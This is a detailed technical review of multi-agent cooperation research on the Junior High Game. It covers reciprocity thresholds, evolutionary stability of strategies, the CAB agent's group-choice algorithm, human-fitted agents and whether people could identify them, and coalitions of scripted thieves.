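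Tit-for-tat isn't stable against every strategy. In a tit-for-tat society, players who always cooperate earn 20 like everyone else, however common they become. Their numbers can therefore grow by chance until defectors can exploit them. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* avoids such ties by requiring that a tiny minority of invaders earn strictly less than the residents. But it considers only one kind of invader at a time, so a norm that passes the test could still fail against two kinds arriving together.

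### When reciprocity pays

This research starts from Axelrod's finding that reciprocity can sustain cooperation among self-interested players. After his second tournament, Axelrod let each program's share of the population grow or shrink with its score. Programs that exploited weak entries did well at first but declined once those entries disappeared. Tit-for-tat became the most common program.

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, set out simple conditions under which five mechanisms can favour cooperation. Apart from direct and indirect reciprocity, they are helping relatives, interacting mainly with neighbours, and competition between groups. His conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity are the two thresholds from earlier, for the chance $w$ of another round and the chance $q$ of knowing a player's reputation:

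$$w > \frac{c}{b}, \qquad q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

Comparing the payoffs explains why the thresholds match. In each table below, the first row gives a reciprocator's payoff against a reciprocator and a defector, and the second row gives a defector's:

$$\text{direct:}\;\begin{pmatrix} \frac{b-c}{1-w} & -c \\ b & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{indirect:}\;\begin{pmatrix} b-c & -c(1-q) \\ b(1-q) & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

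Dividing every entry in the second table by $1-q$ gives the first table, with $q$ in place of $w$. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, likewise concluded that the two mechanisms have the same payoff structure. Knowing how a stranger treated others can sustain cooperation in the same way as meeting that stranger again. Anything that spreads this knowledge, such as the gossip that language model agents exchange in some experiments, raises $q$.

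In the Junior High Game, a player who gives a token away forgoes the 0.95 it would have added if kept, and the partner gains 1.3. Using these as the cost and benefit gives a threshold of

$$\frac{0.95}{1.3} \approx 0.73.$$

Two players would need to expect more than about 3.7 rounds together, or know each other's reputations more than 73% of the time. The first condition is easy to meet in a game of 20 to 30 rounds. But reciprocators also need a foothold. Setting the two strategies' payoffs equal shows that they spread only if their share exceeds

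$$x^* = \frac{c\,(1-w)}{w\,(b-c)}.$$

When matches average 20 rounds, this share is 14% with the Junior High Game's payoffs, compared with less than 3% if the helper gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 3. Reciprocators need to meet each other more often in the Junior High Game because giving is only slightly more valuable than keeping.

Mistakes in assigning reputations also affect which strategies survive. *Exact conditions* examines norms such as Stern Judging, under which players earn a good reputation by helping good players and refusing to help bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing anything else. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability $\mu$, the paper's general result implies that Stern Judging is stable when $(1-2\mu)\,b > c$. When $c/b = 0.73$, this condition holds for error rates up to about 13%.

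These figures are only a rough guide, because Nowak derived his conditions for a simpler game in which players can only help or not help, and a partner's help is always worth the same. In the Junior High Game, a defector can also steal, which weakens the victim's ability to retaliate, and the value of a partner's help depends on the partner's popularity. If two players give each other everything and the weaker one has less than 73% of the stronger one's popularity, the stronger one would have done better in that round by keeping everything.

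Repeated exchange can still benefit the stronger player, because the weaker partner grows. If a player at 200 and a player at 50 exchange everything each round, the stronger player falls to 161 after three rounds. After seven rounds, the stronger player has 189 and the weaker has 187, so the stronger player finally has more than the 186 it would have had by keeping. Nowak's model doesn't include this kind of investment in a partner's strength.

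### What agents can do with partner histories

In a 2026 study, Skaggs and Crandall tested which strategies survive in the Junior High Game itself. They listed strategies and used replicator dynamics to see whether a few agents with one strategy could invade a society whose members all used another. They did this at each of the game's three levels of information.

At the lowest level, where agents see only how the society as a whole behaves, the strategy of keeping every token invaded all the others and resisted invasion by them. This is the usual result in public goods games. By the game's equations, players who start at 100 and always keep their tokens have 82 after twenty rounds, about a quarter of what they would have if they gave to each other.

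At the middle level, agents can reciprocate with each partner separately, but tit-for-tat is harder to define here than in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent with 16 tokens that receives 12 from each of two equally popular partners can't repay both in full. If it receives only 6 in total, it has 10 left after repaying its partners. Skaggs and Crandall had already faced this problem when they fitted a version of tit-for-tat to human play. Their program needed seven settings to handle the first round, to decide whether to match tokens or influence, and to deal with excesses and shortfalls.

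The 2026 study compares seven strategies at this level, six of which reciprocate and differ in how they use leftover tokens:

| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | Gives leftover tokens to random players |
| Preferential | Gives them to random players, favouring influential ones |
| Strengthening | Gives them to random players, favouring friends |
| Defensive | Keeps them |
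| Random | Gives some and steals with others, at random |
| Aggressive | Uses them to steal from random players |
| Parasite | Doesn't reciprocate; steals from one target with all its tokens until the target is weak enough, then chooses another |

Leftover tokens matter because agents can use them to start new exchanges. If all tokens count as leftover in the first round, a society of Defensive agents keeps them all and then has no gifts to return. Cooperative agents begin by giving, so their partners can reciprocate in later rounds.

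Cooperative, Preferential and Parasite were evolutionarily stable in the pairwise tests. Societies of Cooperative or Preferential agents were the most productive at this level, which supports Axelrod's view of reciprocity. When Skaggs and Crandall started with a mixture of strategies but no Parasites, the societies evolved towards cooperation. With Parasites in the mixture, several strategies survived together and Parasites settled at 30 to 40% of the population, whereas the exploiters in Axelrod's simulation died out.

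Strategies usually coexist for long only if each does better when it is rare. Parasites plausibly meet this condition. A few of them can rob many trading players, but as they multiply, they have fewer traders to rob, and they can easily rob one another because they keep no tokens for defence.

This mixture is harder to reconcile with the pairwise results. If Cooperative agents resist a few Parasites and Parasites resist a few Cooperative agents, one of the two strategies should take over, as happened with tit-for-tat and always defecting. But that assumes payoffs change linearly with each strategy's share of the population. They needn't in the Junior High Game, where theft does no damage until the attack is stronger than the defence. The mixed societies also contained more than two strategies. Either fact could explain the difference, but Skaggs and Crandall don't give the payoffs needed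 to tell which does.

The game's equations suggest that Parasites are expensive for everybody. Suppose Parasites hold a share $s$ of the society's total popularity and always steal successfully, while everyone else gives everything away. As long as nobody reaches zero, total popularity then changes each round by

$$6\% - 26\% \times s.$$

If Parasites hold 35% of the popularity, total popularity falls by about 3% a round, compared with 1% if everyone kept their tokens. This is a rough guide, because the Parasites' share of popularity may differ from their share of the population. Still, it shows that cooperation can survive in a society that is getting poorer faster than one with no cooperation.

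### How memory of gifts creates exclusive pairs

Players who choose partners based on past interactions can also exclude others without any theft. *The Giving Game* (Weijland, 2021) proves this for a simple game in which a group of players has one ball. Whoever holds the ball must pass it to another player, who scores a point. Each player remembers how often every other player has passed them the ball and always passes it to the one who has done so most often, choosing freely if there is a tie.

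If no player has any memories at first, the opening pass decides the whole game. The receiver has only been passed the ball by the first player, so they pass it back. Each return strengthens the two players' preference for each other, so they pass the ball back and forth forever, and in a group of ten the other eight never touch it.

Weijland's main theorem is that play always settles into a pair like this, whatever the players remember at the start. The proof is a bound on the number of passes before this happens. When Ann passes to Ben, his count for her rises by one. If she was already one of his favourites, she is now his only favourite, so he returns the ball and they are locked together. If she wasn't, his count for her was below his highest count and can at most equal it after the pass. So until a pair locks, no count can exceed $M$, the highest count at the start. Each of the $N$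 players has $N-1$ counts, so at most $N(N-1)M$ passes can happen before a pair locks. With four players and a highest starting count of 4, the limit is 48.

One of Weijland's examples shows that exclusion can take time to appear. Four players, A, B, C and D, have memories that make them pass the ball in a circle, so everyone scores equally for three laps. By then D has passed to A so often that A favours D as much as B. A and D soon pass only to each other, and B and C never receive the ball again, although all four followed the same rule.

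Weijland asks whether this rule could be an equilibrium strategy, and in his own example it isn't. B knows that A has just passed to B, and A will keep doing so while B remains A's favourite. If B ignores its memory of C and returns the ball to A, the two pass to each other from the start, and B receives every second pass instead of three or four in total. B therefore does better by choosing the player who will return the next favour than by repaying whoever did the most favours in the past.

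The proof doesn't apply directly to the Junior High Game, where players can divide their tokens among several partners, keep them or steal. The Giving Game also has no social loss to measure, since every pass is worth one point whoever receives it. But it shows that exclusive partnerships can form simply because players remember gifts and favour the most frequent giver. No player dislikes outsiders, gains from a shortage of partners or has more power than another. Strengthening, the strategy in the Junior High Game study closest to favouring the most frequent giver, wasn't among the three that proved stable.

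### What changes when agents can watch one another

Agents with the highest level of information in Skaggs and Crandall's study could reward one player for helping another, or follow rules from structural balance theory, such as treating a friend's enemy as an enemy. Cooperation became common in these societies, and productivity was high. The outcome depended heavily on which norms were common at the start, and agents were under pressure to adopt the majority's norm.

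Under some of those norms, players often benefited from exploiting weaker players to a limited extent, and societies tended to settle on fairly cooperative strategies with occasional exploitation. In the Junior High Game societies, the targets were weak players, regardless of their past behavior, whereas theories of indirect reciprocity usually allow punishment for bad behavior. For example, *Exact conditions* describes eight well-known cooperative norms under which good players may refuse to help bad ones without losing their own good reputation. The simpler models can't produce a norm of exploiting the weak because all their players have equal power.

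The most surprising result is that societies dominated by exploiters were often the most productive. Ordinary theft creates no popularity, so it can't make a society grow faster than one in which everybody gives. A society dominated by exploiters could still grow faster than a cautious one whose members keep many of their tokens for defence. But exploitation would have to make players give much more than they otherwise would, because using one token to steal instead of giving it reduces growth about as much as keeping 3.7 tokens instead of giving them.

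A less interesting explanation is that, under the equations, a thief can gain more than a very weak victim has to lose. If the victim has almost nothing, a stolen token can add nearly 1.6 to the society's total, compared with 1.3 for a gift. Part of the exploiters' apparent productivity could come from robbing such players. Skaggs and Crandall don't break down productivity in a way that would separate these explanations, so the result is weak evidence that exploitation benefits a society.

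### Does more information end aggression?

Skaggs and Crandall conclude that greater social awareness changes how aggression arises and persists but doesn't eliminate it. Their results support the claim that aggression can survive when agents see everything, but it isn't present at every information level. In the lowest-information society, everyone ends up keeping their tokens, so nobody steals. Theft appears at the middle level, together with cooperation, because players who trade have fewer tokens left for defence.

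The move from the middle to the highest level fits the paper's claim better. Mostly cooperative agents that occasionally rob weak ones replace the full-time Parasites. Aggression may have fallen a lot as well as changed form, but the study doesn't report what share of tokens went to theft at each level.

Skaggs and Crandall also define each level by how much control agents have over whom they interact with, so control changes along with information. An agent that learns who is weak couldn't exploit that knowledge if it can't single anyone out. To isolate the effect of information, researchers would need to give agents the same control at every level and vary only what they see.

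The study is a three-page extended abstract that omits much of what a reader would need to check it. It gives no population sizes, numbers of runs or game lengths, and it lists the strategies for only the middle level. Even the Parasite isn't fully specified. In the table of strategies it chooses targets at random, but in the main text it attacks weak ones. The difference matters because, under the game's rules, a lone attack on a well-defended player achieves nothing.

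The third project in Skaggs's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Understanding Multi-Agent Decision Making in Complex Societies* (2025), covers the same questions of stability and productivity. Skaggs describes community awareness and higher-order reasoning as critical for sustaining cooperation. The extended abstract supports a weaker conclusion, since Cooperative agents were stable at the middle level even though they couldn't see how others treated one another.

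The choice of starting strategies may matter most, because replicator dynamics can only select among them. *Reactive Strategies* (2014) simulated an infinitely repeated game with strategies that respond only to the co-player's previous move. Cooperation could become established only if the simulation began with at most 6 strategies under one version of the replicator equation, or at most 13 under two others. Those limits don't carry over to the Junior High Game, but they make it risky to generalise from seven strategies that the researchers wrote by hand. For their evolved CAB agents, Skaggs and colleagues instead used a simulation to search through the settings of a single flexible program. This allows a wider range of strategies, but only those the program can express.

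## Games with people: how programs and humans compare

The flexible program is CAB, short for Community-Aware Behavior. A CAB agent plays the Junior High Game by working out which players form groups, choosing a group to support and spending its tokens to help that group. Its behaviour depends on numerical settings, which came from evolution in simulation in the 2024 study with people and from records of human play in the later one. Kretchmer and Crandall call the two kinds of agent eCAB and hCAB, respectively.

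### How a CAB agent chooses its move

At the start of each round, a CAB agent uses the influence table to divide the players into groups. A good division puts players who support one another together and leaves few strong ties between groups. The agent measures this with modularity, which compares the ties inside groups with those one would expect if every player had the same total strength of ties but random partners. The standard definition is

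$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the tie between players $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of $i$'s ties, and $m$ is the total strength of all ties. The last term, $\delta(c_i,c_j)$, is 1 if the two players are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

Suppose six players form two trios. Each player has a tie to both other members of their trio, and one more tie joins a player in one trio to a player in the other. All ties have strength 1. Treating the trios as separate groups gives a modularity of 0.36. Moving one of those two joined players to the other group lowers it to 0.12, and putting all six in one group lowers it to zero.

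An agent can't check every way to divide the players into groups in a large game. Eight players can be divided in 4,140 ways, and twenty in more than 50 trillion. CAB therefore makes one pass of the Louvain method, a common shortcut. The method starts with every player alone and moves players one at a time to whichever group raises modularity the most. When no move helps, it combines each group into a single unit. The result is usually a good division but not always the best one. The Louvain method also can't handle negative ties, so Skaggs and colleagues calculate modularity separately for helpful and harmful influence, then combine the two results using weights set by one of the agent's settings.

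The agent then decides which group it would like to belong to. It considers moving to another group, adding or dropping one member of its current group, and merging its group with another. In a seven-player game with groups of four and three, a member of the larger group could add any of three players, drop any of three, join the other group or merge with it. These eight changes cover a small part of the 64 possible groups that include the agent.

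Each candidate group gets a score between 0 and 1 on five attributes:

| Attribute | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Modularity | The group fits well into a division of the whole society |
| Target strength | The group's combined strength is close to what the agent's settings ask for |
| Prominence | The agent would be popular compared with the other members |
| Familiarity | The members give tokens to the agent |
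| Prosocial behaviour | The members reciprocate with one another |

The agent multiplies each score by a weight from its settings, adds up the results and picks the group with the highest total. The weights matter because some attributes conflict. For example, joining a stronger group often makes the agent less prominent. Suppose one group scores 0.8 for familiarity and 0.3 for target strength, another scores 0.4 and 0.9, and they tie on everything else. An agent that gives familiarity twice the weight of strength prefers the first group, by 1.9 to 1.7. With the weights reversed, it prefers the second, by 2.2 to 1.4. Scoring familiarity lets the agent use direct reciprocity, and scoring prosocial behaviour lets it use indirect reciprocity.

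Finally, the agent divides its tokens. It sets some aside for defence and then considers three kinds of attack. It can retaliate against a player who stole from it, attack someone who attacked its friends, or attack without provocation to strengthen its own group and weaken others. Fourteen settings define these attacks and determine which one, if any, the agent carries out. The agent gives its remaining tokens to members of the chosen group, in amounts that depend partly on how well each has reciprocated. If it finds nobody to give to, it keeps what is left.

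### How evolution chooses the settings

A CAB agent in the 2024 study had 90 settings, 30 for each of three popularity classes that Skaggs and colleagues call poor, middle and rich. An agent was poor when its popularity was below 75% of the society's average, rich when it was above 125%, and middle in between. It used the settings for its current class, so the same agent could trade generously when rich and protect itself when poor.

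Skaggs and colleagues chose the settings with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with agents that had random settings. After every 200 games, it created a new pool by favouring the more successful agents, mixing their settings and making random changes. Success depended on an agent's popularity and on its standing relative to the others. The researchers ran the algorithm for 200 generations, or about 40,000 games, and used the best agents from the last generation.

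The agents evolved in games with other CAB agents, so they were never rewarded for cooperating with people. Games with humans therefore tested whether their way of cooperating worked with unfamiliar partners.

### Measuring inequality and reciprocity

The Gini index measures inequality by comparing every pair of players. If $n$ players have popularities $P_i$ with an average of $\mu$, the index is

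$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_{i,j}|P_i - P_j|.$$

If one of eight players has everything, the index is 0.875, and this maximum gets closer to 1 as the number of players grows. The two public goods groups had the same total, but the group whose members all finished with 29 tokens has an index of zero, while the group that finished with 24, 24, 24 and 44 has an index of 0.13.

Reciprocity measures how much of what players give comes back to them. Let $J_{ij}$ be the total effect of player $i$'s moves on player $j$ over a game, as a share of the effects of all tokens. In *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, Skaggs and Crandall use a measure that simplifies to

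$$R = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\min(J_{ij}, J_{ji}),$$

where a pair counts as zero unless both totals are positive. If Ann's gifts to Ben make up 6% of all effects in a game and Ben's gifts to her make up 4%, each direction of the pair counts as 4%. The part of Ann's generosity that Ben didn't return adds nothing. A second version compares what a player gives in one round with what comes back in the next, which separates quick repayment from exchange that balances only over a whole game.

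### The 2024 study

For the first study with people, Skaggs and colleagues recruited 24 experienced players, who came in groups of eight. They played 18 eight-player games of 21 to 25 rounds. Six games had six people and two CAB agents, six had four of each, and six had two people and six agents. The participants knew that about half of their co-players would be programs, but not which ones. Their pay was proportional to their final popularity.

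The participants can't all have played three games, one with each mix, although the paper reports that they did. The six games with a human majority had 36 places for people but there were only 24 participants, so some people must have played that mix more than once. The six games with a CAB majority had just 12 places for people, so at least half of the participants never played one. Differences between the mixes could therefore partly reflect who was playing.

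On average, people finished somewhat more popular than CAB agents, but the difference was not statistically significant ($F(1,140) = 2.293$, $p = 0.132$). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The researchers call the difference small and conclude that the CAB agents were somewhat effective.

That result doesn't show that people and CAB agents were equally good. An $F$ value of 2.293 means the gap was about 1.5 times its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The 95% range runs from a CAB advantage about a third as large as the observed gap to a human advantage 2.3 times as large. To show equality, the researchers would have needed to choose the largest gap they would consider unimportant and show that the whole range fell within that limit.

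The real uncertainty is probably greater. The 140 in the test result suggests that the analysis treated the 144 final scores as independent, but each person contributed three scores, and players in the same game affect one another's results.

CAB agents had a near-human average, but they did less well in games where people were the majority. They also finished with middling popularity more often, while people tended to finish with very high or very low popularity. An agent with a near-human average can therefore be much less likely to do very badly, but also less likely to do very well.

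### Generous people and cautious programs

The players' token choices show how the strategies differed:

| Player | Gave | Kept | Used to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| People, poor | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| People, middle | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| People, rich | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| CAB agents, all | 63% | 37% | 0.1% |
| CAB agents, poor | 36% | 63% | 0.4% |
| CAB agents, middle | 69% | 31% | 0.01% |
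| CAB agents, rich | 66% | 34% | 0% |

People were more generous than CAB agents, and also more aggressive. People and agents both gave less when they were poor, but the agents cut back much more. Poor agents kept nearly two thirds of their tokens, while poor people still gave away almost two thirds of theirs. Keeping tokens protected the agents but also made them less useful partners when they most needed support.

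Societies with more CAB agents tended to be richer and more equal. The game's equations suggest that they were richer because people stole more than CAB agents did. If every player used their tokens like the average CAB agent, total popularity would grow by about 3.4% a round. If they used them like the average person, it would grow by 2.7%, even though people gave more. If people had kept the tokens they used to steal, growth would have been 4.3%. These figures are approximate because they ignore differences in popularity among players, but they show that CAB agents could make a society richer by avoiding theft, without being better at cooperation than people.

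Skaggs and colleagues report this pattern without a statistical test, and each mix has only six games. The pattern also does not show whether the CAB agents' restraint is a good strategy for an individual. A peaceful agent makes its society richer, but a more aggressive co-player can collect much of the benefit.

One game with four people and four CAB agents shows how this can happen. In round 7, one person attacked another. The victim and a human friend retaliated over the following rounds, but a CAB agent that was also the victim's friend did not. Meanwhile, the human friend had formed a close trading group with two other CAB agents, and became strong while occasionally attacking outsiders. The two agents reduced their support after such attacks, but they neither joined in nor responded to the growing threat from their partner. The CAB program allows agents to attack in defence of friends,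 but with the evolved settings they hardly ever did, and coordinated thieves could easily steal from them.

### Teaching CAB to play like people

Because evolution had produced agents with unusually little aggression, Skaggs and Crandall tried to learn settings from human games. They collected 66 games, mostly with experienced players. Forty-seven had only human players, and the other 19 also included programs. They randomly reserved 15 of the all-human games for testing. From the remaining 51 games, they took 335 player records, each containing one person's token choices in one game and the information they had in each round.

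The study compared two ideas about how people play, one that they follow a version of tit-for-tat and the other that they think in terms of groups, as a CAB agent does. The tit-for-tat program had seven settings and the CAB program had thirty, with no separate sets for rich and poor players. The extra settings give CAB more ways to match any kind of behaviour, so a better fit for CAB doesn't by itself prove that people reason about groups.

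The researchers also compared two ways of fitting each program. One, particle swarm optimization, looks for the single group of settings that best predicts the average person's choices. It tries many candidates at once and gradually moves them towards those with the smallest errors.

The other method tries to reproduce the spread of human strategies. It maintains 100 versions of the program and measures how well each one predicts every player record. The error of version $\pi$ on record $\gamma$ is

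$$\delta_\gamma^\pi = \frac{1}{T_\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T_\gamma} \text{dist}\big(a^\gamma(t), a^\pi(t)\big),$$

where $T_\gamma$ is the number of rounds, $a^\gamma(t)$ is what the person did in round $t$ and $a^\pi(t)$ is what the program would have done in the same situation. A version counts as a good match if its error is within 0.01 of the best one for that record. The method saves a small set of versions that includes a good match for every record, then creates the rest of the next generation by mixing and changing existing settings. Versions that match more people have more influence on the next generation and on the final population.

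Saving a matching agent for each player's record preserves unusual behavior. If nine people trade peacefully and one steals, a model of the average player might never steal or might make everyone steal a little. A set of individually matched agents can include nine traders and one thief.

### Which programs produced human-like societies

Skaggs and Crandall then simulated societies that each contained only one kind of agent. For each kind, they ran four simulations of each of the 15 test games, 60 in all, using the same number of players, starting popularities and number of rounds as the original game. The kinds of agent included eCAB agents and a program that allocated tokens at random in roughly human proportions.

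They compared the societies on eleven measures, including average popularity, the Gini index, token use and both forms of reciprocity. Other measures covered how many partners players gave to, how evenly they divided their gifts and how strongly the society split into groups. The researchers combined these measures into one number, the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}.$$

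Here $\mathbf{x}$ contains the measures for an agent society, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ contains the human averages, and $\Sigma$ describes how the measures vary together across human games. A difference from the human averages counts for more if human games rarely differ that much. With only one measure, $D$ would be the number of standard deviations between the society and the human average.

| Society | Gave | Kept | Stole | Distance from human games |
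|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 19% | 6% | – |
| CAB fitted to the spread of players (hCAB) | 74% | 19% | 7% | 3.393 |
| eCAB | 95% | 5% | 0% | 7.089 |
| Tit-for-tat fitted to the spread | 70% | 15% | 15% | 7.656 |
| CAB fitted to the average player | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.216 |
| Tit-for-tat fitted to the average | 97% | 3% | 0% | 11.565 |
| Random | 72% | 24% | 4% | 18.822 |

A statistical test could distinguish every society from the human games ($p < 0.001$) except hCAB ($p = 0.486$). Modelling the spread of players instead of the average player reduced the distance from the human games by 3.9 for tit-for-tat and 5.8 for CAB. Switching from tit-for-tat to CAB reduced it by 2.3 when both programs modelled the average player and 4.3 when both modelled the spread. Allowing players to differ therefore helped more than assuming they think about groups, though the best result needed both.

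The random program used its tokens in almost the same proportions as humans did, but it produced the least human-like society. Who receives the tokens evidently matters as much as how many tokens players give away.

CAB fitted to the average player gave away every token, while the human players gave away 75%. One possible reason is that giving was the most common choice, so predicting it nearly every time kept the error low. The simulation may also have removed the reasons to do anything else, because agents in a society of identical, peaceful agents don't need to defend themselves or retaliate. A program can predict individual moves in human games reasonably well and still produce an unrealistic society when its own choices determine what happens next.

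The eCAB figures also differ from the 2024 results, in which the evolved agents kept 37% of their tokens in games with people. Here they kept only 5%, but they had different co-players and came from a new round of evolution with one set of settings instead of three. The name eCAB therefore covers agents that can behave quite differently.

### How close is the match?

A $p$ value of 0.486 means that the test found no clear difference, but it doesn't show that the societies were the same. The test did detect differences for the five other programs, so it wasn't too insensitive to find any. But the researchers had only 15 human test games for estimating how eleven measures vary together, which requires estimating 66 separate numbers.

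The distance is also hard to interpret. On eleven measures, a randomly chosen human game would typically be a little more than 3 away from the human average. A distance of 3.393 is therefore a very good match if it is typical of a single hCAB game, but a less impressive one if it is for the average of all 60 simulated games, because averaging should remove most of the variation between games. The paper's definition refers to the measures "for a given type" of society, which could mean either.

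People changed their token allocations from round to round more than hCABs did. An hCAB society can therefore match human levels of inequality and theft even though its members stick to their partners and habits more consistently than people do. This matters for anyone who uses hCABs to study how alliances break up, because such a study needs to reproduce sudden changes of behaviour.

Tit-for-tat agents often reversed their behaviour from one round to the next and then reversed it again, so their allocations were very similar to those of two rounds earlier. This can happen because each agent copies what others did in the last round. For example, if Ann gives to Ben while Ben gives to Cal, then in the next round Ben may give to Ann while Cal gives to Ben, and the round after that may repeat the first.

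The test games were also new to the programs, but the same people may have played in both the training and test games, because the researchers split the data by game. The result shows that the model works for new games from this pool of players, but it doesn't show how well the model would work for different people.

### Could people identify the programs?

Matching a society's averages doesn't guarantee that each agent seems human. Skaggs and Crandall therefore asked eight people with experience of the game to play with hCABs and try to identify them. In each of four periods, they randomly divided the participants into two groups of four and added four hCABs to each group. The eight resulting games lasted between 15 and 21 rounds. After each game, the participants labelled every co-player as a human or a bot in a survey, knowing that the game had included four humans and four bots.

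Participants correctly judged whether a co-player was a bot or a human 56.7% of the time. The researchers compare this with a chance rate of 57.1% and conclude that people couldn't tell hCABs from humans. That baseline is misleading because it is the highest score a person can expect without any information about the players. Four of each participant's seven co-players were bots, so someone who always answered "bot" would be right 57.1% of the time.

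Other ways of guessing produce lower scores. Always answering "human" would be right 43% of the time, and a coin toss would be right half the time. Since participants knew the number of bots, many might have labelled exactly four players that way. Choosing those four at random would produce an expected accuracy of

$$\left(\frac{4}{7}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^2 = \frac{25}{49} \approx 51\%.$$

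The appropriate baseline depends on whether the survey required participants to choose exactly four bots. The supplement's notes on the study describe consent, payment and a high-score list, but don't specify this.

If everyone answered every question, there were $8 \times 4 \times 7 = 224$ judgments, of which about 127 were correct. Always answering "bot" would have produced 128 correct answers, while randomly labeling four players as bots would have produced about 114 on average. If each completed survey is treated as independent, the participants did better than random labeling by about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence that they could identify some of the bots.

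It is equally weak evidence that they couldn't. Under the same assumption, the 95% range for their accuracy is about 50% to 64%. The true uncertainty is larger because the same eight people made all the judgments, and several of them judged the same player in the same game. If one participant had been 80% accurate instead of 56.7%, the overall score would have risen by nearly three percentage points. Reliably distinguishing 57% accuracy from 51% would take more than 500 independent judgments.

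The overall accuracy also combines the ability to identify bots with the ability to identify humans. A participant who calls everyone a bot identifies every bot and no humans, but gets the same total score as someone who correctly identifies 57% of each and so can partly tell them apart. Reporting the two rates separately would show whether participants could distinguish bots from humans or simply preferred one answer.

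Participants didn't clearly identify the hCABs, although there were measurable differences in behaviour that they could have used. People in these games used 15% of their tokens to steal, gave 60% and kept 25%, while hCABs used 5% to steal, gave 75% and kept 20%. The researchers suggest that people's greater aggression may explain why hCABs were slightly more popular from round 5 onwards, since some attacks led to long fights.

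The 2024 study raises a similar doubt about using human guesses as the test. Skaggs and colleagues report that people couldn't identify their CAB agents either, although those agents almost never stole and kept more than twice as many tokens as people did. If players miss differences that large, their failure to recognise hCABs is weak evidence that the programs closely imitate humans. Participants also had to guess while trying to become popular. In the hCAB study, they earned about $16 an hour and competed for places on a popularity leaderboard, and neither incentive rewarded correct guesses.

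Individual games offer some better evidence that hCABs can respond to social situations as people do. In one game, two people attacked each other. In the next round, three of the four hCABs and both of the other people sided with the better-connected player and attacked the other. The evolved agents in the 2024 example had stayed out of such a dispute. One game can't show how often hCABs take sides, but it does show that the fitted program can. Kretchmer and Crandall later found that hCABs are still vulnerable to organised theft.

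### How much human players vary

Human behaviour itself differed between these studies:

| Games | Gave | Kept | Used to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 all-human test games | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 2024 study | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| hCAB identification study | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Participants in the identification study used more than twice the share of their tokens to steal that players in the test games did. The equations imply that total popularity would grow by less than half a percent a round if everyone in a society played like the study participants, compared with about 3% if everyone played like the test-game players. The identification study had only eight participants, so a few aggressive people could account for much of the difference. They also had different co-players and incentives.

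An agent can therefore seem humanlike compared with one group of people and unusually peaceful compared with another. The hCABs behaved much as they had in the simulations, but their behavior no longer matched that of the people they played with. Skaggs and Crandall caution that other communities might have very different norms. Herrmann and colleagues' public goods experiment showed how large such differences can be.

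Small groups of experienced volunteers are useful for discovering what an agent can do, because they understand the rules and can exploit weaknesses that a beginner might miss. In the 2024 games, agents with no training on human play formed lasting partnerships with such people, but didn't help their friends fight back. These volunteers had already learned how others tend to play, though, and they may enjoy the game more than most people would. Beginners might give less at first, miss opportunities to form groups or fail to recognise threats.

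The results also come from societies of about eight players, small enough for everyone to watch everyone else and for a single alliance to include half the society. The data can't show how people would behave in a game with a hundred players, where they would have to ignore most of the influence table or rely on others to tell them about it.

These limits also apply when hCABs replace people in later experiments. Kretchmer and Crandall, for example, tested new agents in societies where half the players were hCABs. Researchers can run a hundred games this way without recruiting anyone, but the hCABs can represent only habits that the CAB program can express and that appeared in the 335 player records.

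## Tests against coalitions of thieves

A CAT (Conspiring Autonomous Thief) is a scripted player that joins other CATs to rob the weakest outsider. Skaggs and colleagues wrote the script to test whether CAB agents, which choose a group and support it, could also protect that group's members.

In the first round, a CAT keeps all its tokens. In every later round, it steals from the weakest player who isn't a CAT and still has some popularity. If no such player is left, it keeps all its tokens.

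Keeping all its tokens in the first round protects a CAT and identifies it to other CATs. Players can't see one another's tokens, but they can see this signal in the influence table. A player at 100 who keeps everything adds 19 to their influence on themselves and nothing to their influence on anyone else. After that, the CATs don't need to communicate, because they can all see who the weakest outsider is. The Parasite strategy that Skaggs and Crandall simulated, by contrast, robs without accomplices.

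### Why two thieves can ruin eight players

Suppose two CATs face eight players who keep all their tokens in every round. Everyone starts at 100, and from the second round both CATs spend everything on the same target. The game's equations give these results:

| After round | Each CAT | First victim | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 95 | 66 | 98 |
| 3 | 96 | 26 | 97 |
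| 4 | 103 | 0 | 96 |

A lone CAT would get nothing here, but two together overcome the same defence, and the victim has less to defend with each round. The CATs then move on to the next player. By the end of round 19, all eight victims are at zero and each CAT has 188.

The eight players start with four times as much popularity as the CATs, but each one faces the attack alone. They could easily win together. If six of the seven players other than the first victim used all their tokens against the CATs in round 3, with three players attacking each CAT, both CATs would end the round with popularity below 2. This would use 2.5% of the tokens the eight players have over thirty rounds.

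### The 2024 experiment

Skaggs and colleagues put eight CAB agents in a society with two CATs for 30 rounds. They compared agents with different settings, some evolved from random starting values and others written by hand, and varied whether the agents met CATs while evolving. The table gives average final popularity, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the average over all ten players, which can be calculated from the other two columns.

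| CAB settings | CATs in training? | CAB | CAT | All ten players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved from random values | No | 15.7 (±4.2) | 146.6 (±5.0) | 42 |
| Evolved from random values | Yes | 71.5 (±1.1) | 65.3 (±3.4) | 70 |
| Set by hand to defend friends | – | 262.4 (±11.0) | 13.2 (±6.6) | 213 |
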